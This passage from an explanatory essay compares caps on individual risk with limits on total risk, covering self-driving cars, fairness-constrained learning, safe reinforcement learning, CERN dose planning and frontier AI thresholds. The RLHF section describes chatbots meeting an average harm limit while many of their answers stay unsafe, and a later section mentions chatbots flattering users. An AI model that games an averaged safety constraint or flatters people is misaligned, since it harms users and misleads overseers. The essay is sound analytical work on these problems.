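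These averages can't show that the fleet keeps every person's risk below a cap. The table also doesn't list children, old people or people with disabilities separately, and Koopman and Widen especially want regulators to check the risks to these groups.

Waymo's taxis have driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, a hazard to children in particular, and the company changed the software in 2025 to prevent this. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the change worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, and crash totals would not reveal such a hazard until a car hit a child.

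### The cost of waiting

Safety conditions also do harm if they keep a safer fleet off the road. According to Koopman and Widen, a 2017 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves popularized the idea that self-driving cars should be deployed once they are 10% safer than human drivers. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, makes a related complaint in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

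Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent 13 injury crashes every week and one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days. If a regulator stopped the fleet until it was perfect and human drivers replaced it, we would expect nearly 700 more injury crashes a year, about 46 of them with serious or fatal injuries, and the regulator would have to justify that harm.

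This is a strong argument against stopping all of Waymo's cars because of the school buses, but a much weaker one against making the company solve the problem. There are usually options between leaving a fleet unchanged and shutting it down. Waymo, for example, could keep its cars away from school bus routes at certain hours and lose only a few trips.

The argument also assumes that the fleet is already safer than human drivers. Some supporters of fast deployment would accept more deaths now in return for better technology later. Koopman and Widen object that this puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones, with no guarantee of that benefit. Waymo's record isn't evidence that another company's cars are safe, especially if that company has yet to publish its mileage. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 74 million miles, so a new company with a small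 fleet would need many years to show a 10% reduction in deaths.

### What governments require

A European Commission expert group published 20 recommendations on self-driving vehicles in 2020. As Koopman and Widen summarize them, the first is that no category of road user should face an increased risk of harm, even if total harm falls. The fifth goes further and suggests that cars adapt their behaviour to correct existing inequalities in risk, for example by giving cyclists more protection than they have now. The recommendations do not bind manufacturers. They protect groups but set no numerical limit on any individual's risk.

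In 2017, Germany's ethics commission considered licensing automated vehicles justified only if they promised to cause less total harm than human drivers, a condition it called a positive balance of risks. It also held that a car must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the danger. Koopman and Widen propose a similar rule that once a crash is likely, the car may not steer into anyone who was not already in danger. Under this rule, a car about to hit a tree could not swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers.

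The German Act on Autonomous Driving, passed in 2021, requires a car's accident-avoidance system to avoid and reduce harm and to put human life first. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not choose between them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The Act sets no maximum risk per person, so a manufacturer could comply even if its cars routinely gave lorries more room and cyclists less.

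Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them. The first aim sets a higher standard than Waymo's comparison with average human drivers, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The second aim concerns total risk. Neither mentions moving risk between groups, although the Law Commissions had recommended in 2022 that the rules prevent risk from being transferred to vulnerable people. The principles could still include such a rule. The government announced in 2025 that the full scheme would start in the second half of 2027.

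American regulators mostly act on particular hazards. They can seek a recall if a feature creates an unreasonable risk, without showing that the whole fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo must therefore still stop for school buses, even with a good overall record. This approach protects small groups whose risk an average could hide, but usually only after the cars are on the road and people have reported incidents.

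## Caps in machine-learning objectives

The Munich planner applies its cap while the car is driving, by rejecting paths that would put anyone at too much risk. Designers can also build a cap into training, so that a system learns to stay within it.

### A learner and a regulator

In supervised learning, a program learns to make predictions from examples with known answers. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the examples, so it can leave a small group of people with a high error rate. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, study a cap called bounded group loss. The program has to

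minimize E[loss], subject to E[loss | group a] ≤ ζ for every group a,

where E stands for the average, the loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and ζ is the cap.

In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) treat this kind of problem as a game between a learner that trains models and a regulator that sets a weight for each group.

1. The regulator starts with an extra weight of zero for every group.
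2. The learner trains the model with the lowest weighted sum of group errors. Each group's weight is its share of the population plus its extra weight.
3. The regulator raises the extra weight of each group whose error is above the cap. It lowers the weight of each group below the cap, but never to less than zero.
4. They repeat the last two steps many times. The result is the whole collection of models, from which the system picks one at random.

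The extra weights are the Lagrange multipliers from the earlier problem of combining a cap with a total, and here they are found by trial and error. As an illustration, suppose the learner can produce only two models and the cap on each group's error is 20%.

| Model | Majority (90% of people) | Minority (10%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Second | 10% | 15% | 10.5% |
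| First a third of the time, second the rest | 8.3% | 20% | 9.5% |

The learner begins with the first model, which has the lower overall error. The minority's error is 10 points above the cap, so the regulator gives the minority more weight. Once the extra weight passes 0.2, the learner switches to the second model. The minority's error drops to 5 points below the cap, and the regulator starts to lower the weight. Over many rounds, the learner uses the first model a third of the time. The extra weight hovers around 0.2, which is the cap's shadow price, meaning that loosening the cap by one point would lower the overall error by 0.2 points.

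The mixture meets the cap only if the system picks a model at random for each decision. A company that picked one model at random and used it for every decision would have a one in three chance of giving the minority a 30% error rate.

Diana and colleagues proved that the game gets as close as desired to the lowest error the caps allow, provided the learner can find the best model in every round. The learner can do this for linear regression, but for yes-or-no predictions it can usually only approximate the best model. The proof also uses a very large number of rounds, about 290,000 for four groups and a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

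### What the caps cost

Diana and colleagues measured the trade-off on arrest records from Broward County, Florida, using them to predict whether someone would reoffend within two years. A false positive, meaning a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend, can lead to mistaken imprisonment. When the model minimized only overall error, the highest false-positive rate in any group was about 37%. Capping every group's rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and capping it at zero gave 44%.

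The last five points of protection therefore raise overall error by five points. They also make the model useless, because the simplest way to avoid every false positive is to predict that nobody will reoffend. A designer who looked only at the cap would not notice this.

Capping errors gave every group a lower error rate than equalizing them did. When Diana and colleagues minimized the highest error rate among groups defined by race or sex, the groups' rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%. A method that forced the rates to be roughly equal left every group at 38% to 39%. The equality term in the Munich planner's score can likewise leave everyone worse off.

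A model that meets a cap in training may exceed it on new data. In Diana and colleagues' test on internet traffic, the highest group error was 0.22% on the training data and 0.29% on held-out data. They reasonably call this strong performance, but a model that met a cap of 0.25% in training would have exceeded it on the held-out data. The guarantee in *Fair Regression* likewise lets a group's loss exceed the cap by a margin that shrinks as the data on that group grow. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups, which ordinary training is most likely to neglect.

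Sometimes no model can meet every cap. Agarwal and colleagues propose an algorithm that checks for this and returns no model when it happens. They then suggest collecting more data on the group that is over the cap, or finding features that predict its outcomes better. This is better than loosening the cap straight away, because the failure may come from poor data.

### A cap for every example

A cap on a group's average error can still allow much higher errors for some people in the group, a weakness that multicalibration shares. In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) capped the loss on every training example, with a separate multiplier for each. In one test, a model had to assign a probability of at least 60% to the correct label of every training photograph. It classified 92% of new photographs correctly, compared with 93% for a model trained in the ordinary way.

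A second test, on guessing people's ages from photographs, used a cap of zero error. No model could meet it, because some photographs appeared twice in the data with different ages. Some of the multipliers apparently grew without limit, and both the average and the largest errors were worse than with ordinary training.

Ramirez and colleagues then used a soft cap, which lets examples exceed the cap but adds a penalty proportional to the square of the excess. This solved the training problem. At the best settings, the average squared error on new photographs was 0.37 or 0.38, compared with 0.42 for ordinary training. But the largest squared error was between 10.8 and 11.4, depending on the strength of the penalty, compared with 11.1 for ordinary training.

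With ordinary training, the largest error on the training photographs was only 0.37, about a thirtieth of the largest error on new photographs. Capping the error for everyone in the training data therefore does little for the person with the largest error when the system is used later. It can still help the wider group of people with large errors. When Ramirez and colleagues used the method to train a language model on human preferences, fewer of the test examples had very high losses.

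### Why a bound on the average protects nobody in particular

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action in each situation, and an episode is one run of the task. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost for unwanted events. If *R* is the total reward in an episode, *C* the total cost and *d* the budget, the system has to

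maximize E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d.

A common method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, and raises the multiple when the average cost is over budget.

For example, a delivery robot might work each day in one of ten districts, chosen at random. Each unit of cost stands for the same small risk to that district's residents, and the budget is 25. One day in ten is bad and has a cost of 100, while the others have a cost of zero. The bad days could fall at random, or they could be the days the robot spends in one district.

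| What the designer limits to 25 | Bad days fall at random | Bad days all fall in one district |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all days | 10, met | 10, met |
| Average for each district | 10 in each, met | 100 in one, broken |
| Average of the worst tenth of days | 100, broken | 100, broken |

The usual constraint, shown in the first row, permits both patterns. It lets the low risk in the nine safe districts offset the high risk in the dangerous one, whose residents do not benefit from this.

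Only the second row distinguishes the two patterns, so it is the closest counterpart of a cap on individual risk. It requires a cost estimate and a multiplier for each district, while a true cap on individual risk would require them for each person. The designer has to know whom each episode affects, and the standard problem does not include this information.

The constraint in the third row limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average harm in the worst tenth of episodes. It depends on how severe that harm is, regardless of who suffers it, so it more closely resembles the Dutch limits on large accidents. It is also harder to estimate, because only a tenth of the episodes are used.

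A designer can also limit the expected future cost from every situation (state) the robot might reach, so that safe situations can't offset dangerous ones. The robot then has to predict costs in situations it has rarely met, and it must have an acceptable action available in each. If it could reach a place with no safe way out, it has to learn to turn back earlier.

A guarantee that holds throughout training may limit only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy the system runs while it learns has an expected cost within the budget, but a single run can still exceed the budget.

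### How often trained policies break their limits

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on tasks in which a simulated robot must navigate among hazards. The cost budget was 25 per episode, and they ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. These are the results for the only task on which they tested all five algorithms.

| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
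|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept the average within the budget, and it earned very little reward. On two other tasks, the worst tenth of episodes reached 10 to 18 times the budget. Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task exceeded the budget on average, and none kept the worst tenth of episodes within the budget of 25. Each result comes from one to four training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such large excesses.

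Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger constraints on the first task. One method learned which states were likely to lead to a violation and focused on avoiding violations there. Another gave the robot a running count of its remaining budget, much like a privacy budget, and replaced its reward with a penalty once the budget was gone. Two more raised the penalty according to the worst episodes. None of these methods brought the worst tenth within the budget. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the cost for the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

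Simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit did better. On the two speed-limit tasks with the worst violations, several methods met the limit without losing much reward, including simply training against a budget lower than the real one. Tetteh and Fleming think this is because a running robot can often produce an episode that is both safe and rewarding, while their navigating robot rarely could. If so, a designer should first check whether such episodes exist. When they don't, a slower robot or a different route may help more than a larger penalty.

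Systems can also do harm while they are still learning. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, counts violations during training. The method that learned fastest on five of the eight tasks had the most violations on seven, and on one task its average overshoot was larger than the entire budget. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, an algorithm can avoid all violations after an initial phase in which it gathers estimates, but the policies it runs in that phase may be unsafe. Unsafe policies do no harm in a simulator, but on a real street they would put people at risk, and a cap should cover those people too.

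### Safe answers that pay for unsafe ones

Developers have used the same kind of constraint on chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a scoring model learns from people's judgements which answers they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and maximizes the helpfulness score while limiting the harm score. The paper starts with a constraint on every possible answer, but replaces it with a limit on the average harm score because safety is hard to guarantee for every answer.

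Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". Suppose an answer counts as safe if its harm score is zero or less. If a chatbot gives two answers with scores of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so it meets the limit on average harm even though the second answer is unsafe.

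They fix this by replacing each score *C* with max(0, *C*) before averaging. The scores become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the very safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. The new score has the same form as the excess term in a soft cap. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead averages first and then applies the maximum, so the penalty is max(0, −2.5) = 0. Its developers chose to limit the average because they expect a rule for every answer to make training brittle.

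Peng and colleagues' experiments support their argument. They started with a chatbot that already met the limit on the average, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with that limit made it no safer, but training with the corrected scores reduced the number of unsafe answers. The researchers concede that it may be impossible to find a chatbot that is safe on every prompt.

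A trained model may also fail to meet the limit on the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* does not formally guarantee that the model will meet the limit, and proposes a method that would guarantee it with a stated probability.

Even a limit on every answer's harm score would not cap each person's risk. The score is a model's output and not a probability of injury, and an answer may endanger someone other than the user. Risks can also build up for a person who asks for advice every day, as they do for the courier who meets thousands of delivery vehicles.

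### Planning work in radioactive areas

The most literal use of both rules in software is in planning work on radioactive equipment. Sakharov sets out the calculation for the Large Hadron Collider, which belongs to the CERN laboratory. The planned dose of worker *i* is the dose rate at each point on the worker's path, added up over time:

Dᵢ = ∫ (dose rate at worker i's position at time t) dt.

Sakharov adds that lowering the collective dose must not give any one worker an unacceptable dose. The problem therefore has the same form as minimizing total risk under a hard cap on each person's risk, with doses in place of risks.

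The planner can change the order of the tasks, the number of workers and the time each one spends in the area. For example, a room may have two radioactive parts to remove. Part A gives workers anywhere in the room 2 mSv an hour and takes one hour to remove, and part B gives them 1 mSv an hour and takes three hours. Each worker receives another 0.2 mSv on the way in and out, and the limit is 2 mSv per person.

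| Order | Dose from the work itself | Workers needed | Dose per worker | Collective dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 person-mSv | 4 | 1.7 mSv | 6.8 person-mSv |
| B, then A | 11 person-mSv | 7 | 1.8 mSv | 12.4 person-mSv |

Removing the stronger source first nearly halves the collective dose. One worker doing the whole job in that order would receive 6.2 mSv, so the individual limit adds 0.6 person-mSv to the total.

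According to *Radiation protection at CERN* (2013), planners estimate the individual and collective doses for all work in controlled radiation areas. CERN uses both estimates, among other criteria, to assign each job to one of three levels of scrutiny, and jobs at the highest level need approval from a special committee. For the middle level, *SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2019) gives a hard limit of 5 person-millisieverts per job for the whole team, with far stricter limits for individuals. One equipment replacement in February 2016 used 1.7 of the 5 person-millisieverts.

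A cap on the total goes beyond the ICRP's scheme, which has no fixed collective limit. Such a cap would block even the better order in the example, so the planners would have to wait for the radioactivity to decay, add shielding or send in a robot. *Safety* (2017) describes how planners of work on the collider look for such changes. They map the dose rates, calculate everyone's dose under a proposed plan, find the steps that contribute most, and repeat the calculation after each revision.

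With many workers and tasks, there are too many plans to check by hand, and a large share break some limit. *A genetic algorithm approach to optimization for the radiological worker allocation problem* tests a method that repeatedly combines and alters the better plans. The method quickly found plans that met the individual dose limits and other constraints, and it performed better than two older methods.

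Planning is simpler for a single robot, because its own dose is also the total dose. In simulations in *Radiation-Aware Path Planning Framework for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Hazardous Environments*, a radiation-aware route planner cut the dose by 21% to 47% compared with a standard planner in static surroundings.

These methods suit a fleet of delivery vehicles well, since the fleet could also choose routes and times that lower the total risk while keeping each resident's risk within the limit. But CERN measures doses during a job and uses them to check and revise its plan, and the fleet's operator would have no such measurements.

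### Limits on general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models can help with almost any task, including dangerous ones, so their developers cannot list everyone a model might harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of limit for the most advanced models.

- A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training.
- A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, such as give useful help to someone building a biological weapon.
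- A risk threshold depends on the estimated probability and severity of harm.

Only a risk threshold could directly limit total harm or individual risk. When Koessler and colleagues surveyed the field, developers had adopted capability thresholds and did not appear to have clear limits on the probability and severity of harm they would accept. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement let them define these by capability.

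Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for a larger role, and warn that a strict risk limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Their approach is sensible for now, but how well a capability threshold protects people depends on the judgement linking that capability to harm. Outsiders can't check that judgement if the developer never states the risk it accepts.

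The EU's AI Act does not set a numerical limit on harm either. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives the model's provider additional duties. Measures against systemic risk should be proportionate to its severity and probability. For AI systems in high-risk uses, the Act will require the remaining risk to be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. None of these rules specifies how much risk one person may bear.

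Developers and researchers concentrate mostly on harms that are large in total. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. One influential proposal for AI safety cases defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues object that this definition leaves out smaller harms, such as psychological harm from chatbots that flatter their users. They also find that advanced AI has no established standards from which a developer could derive safety requirements.

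On this evidence, developers' frameworks and EU law focus more on total harm than on individual risk, but quantify neither. Developers revise their frameworks often, so newer versions may differ.

Whether risk thresholds favour general welfare over individual liberties depends on how the regulator writes them. Koessler and colleagues observe that thresholds tend to favour general welfare, but their examples include Britain's cap on the public's risk from nuclear plants and stricter American limits for oil and gas facilities near schools and hospitals.

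Neither kind of limit would be enough for general-purpose AI. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and seriously harms 100 of them in a year. The average risk is one in 10 million, and the total is far too small to count as a catastrophe. But if all 100 come from 10,000 users in a mental health crisis, each of those users faces a risk of 1%. A cap on individual risk would forbid that level of risk, provided the developer could identify the group.

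A cap of one in 10,000 on each person's annual risk of death would still permit 800,000 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion. For harms that could strike anyone, such as a worldwide disaster, the limit on the total therefore has to be much stricter than the cap implies.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers adopt the British rule of making risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They recognize that if human extinction counts as an infinite harm, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any cost. They think ALARP's test of gross disproportion eases this problem, because it gives the developer a point at which to stop reducing risk.

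But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the developer would still have to give extinction a finite value. The HSE also pairs ALARP with an upper limit on risk. Without that limit, a developer could accept a very high risk by showing that reducing it would be extremely expensive.
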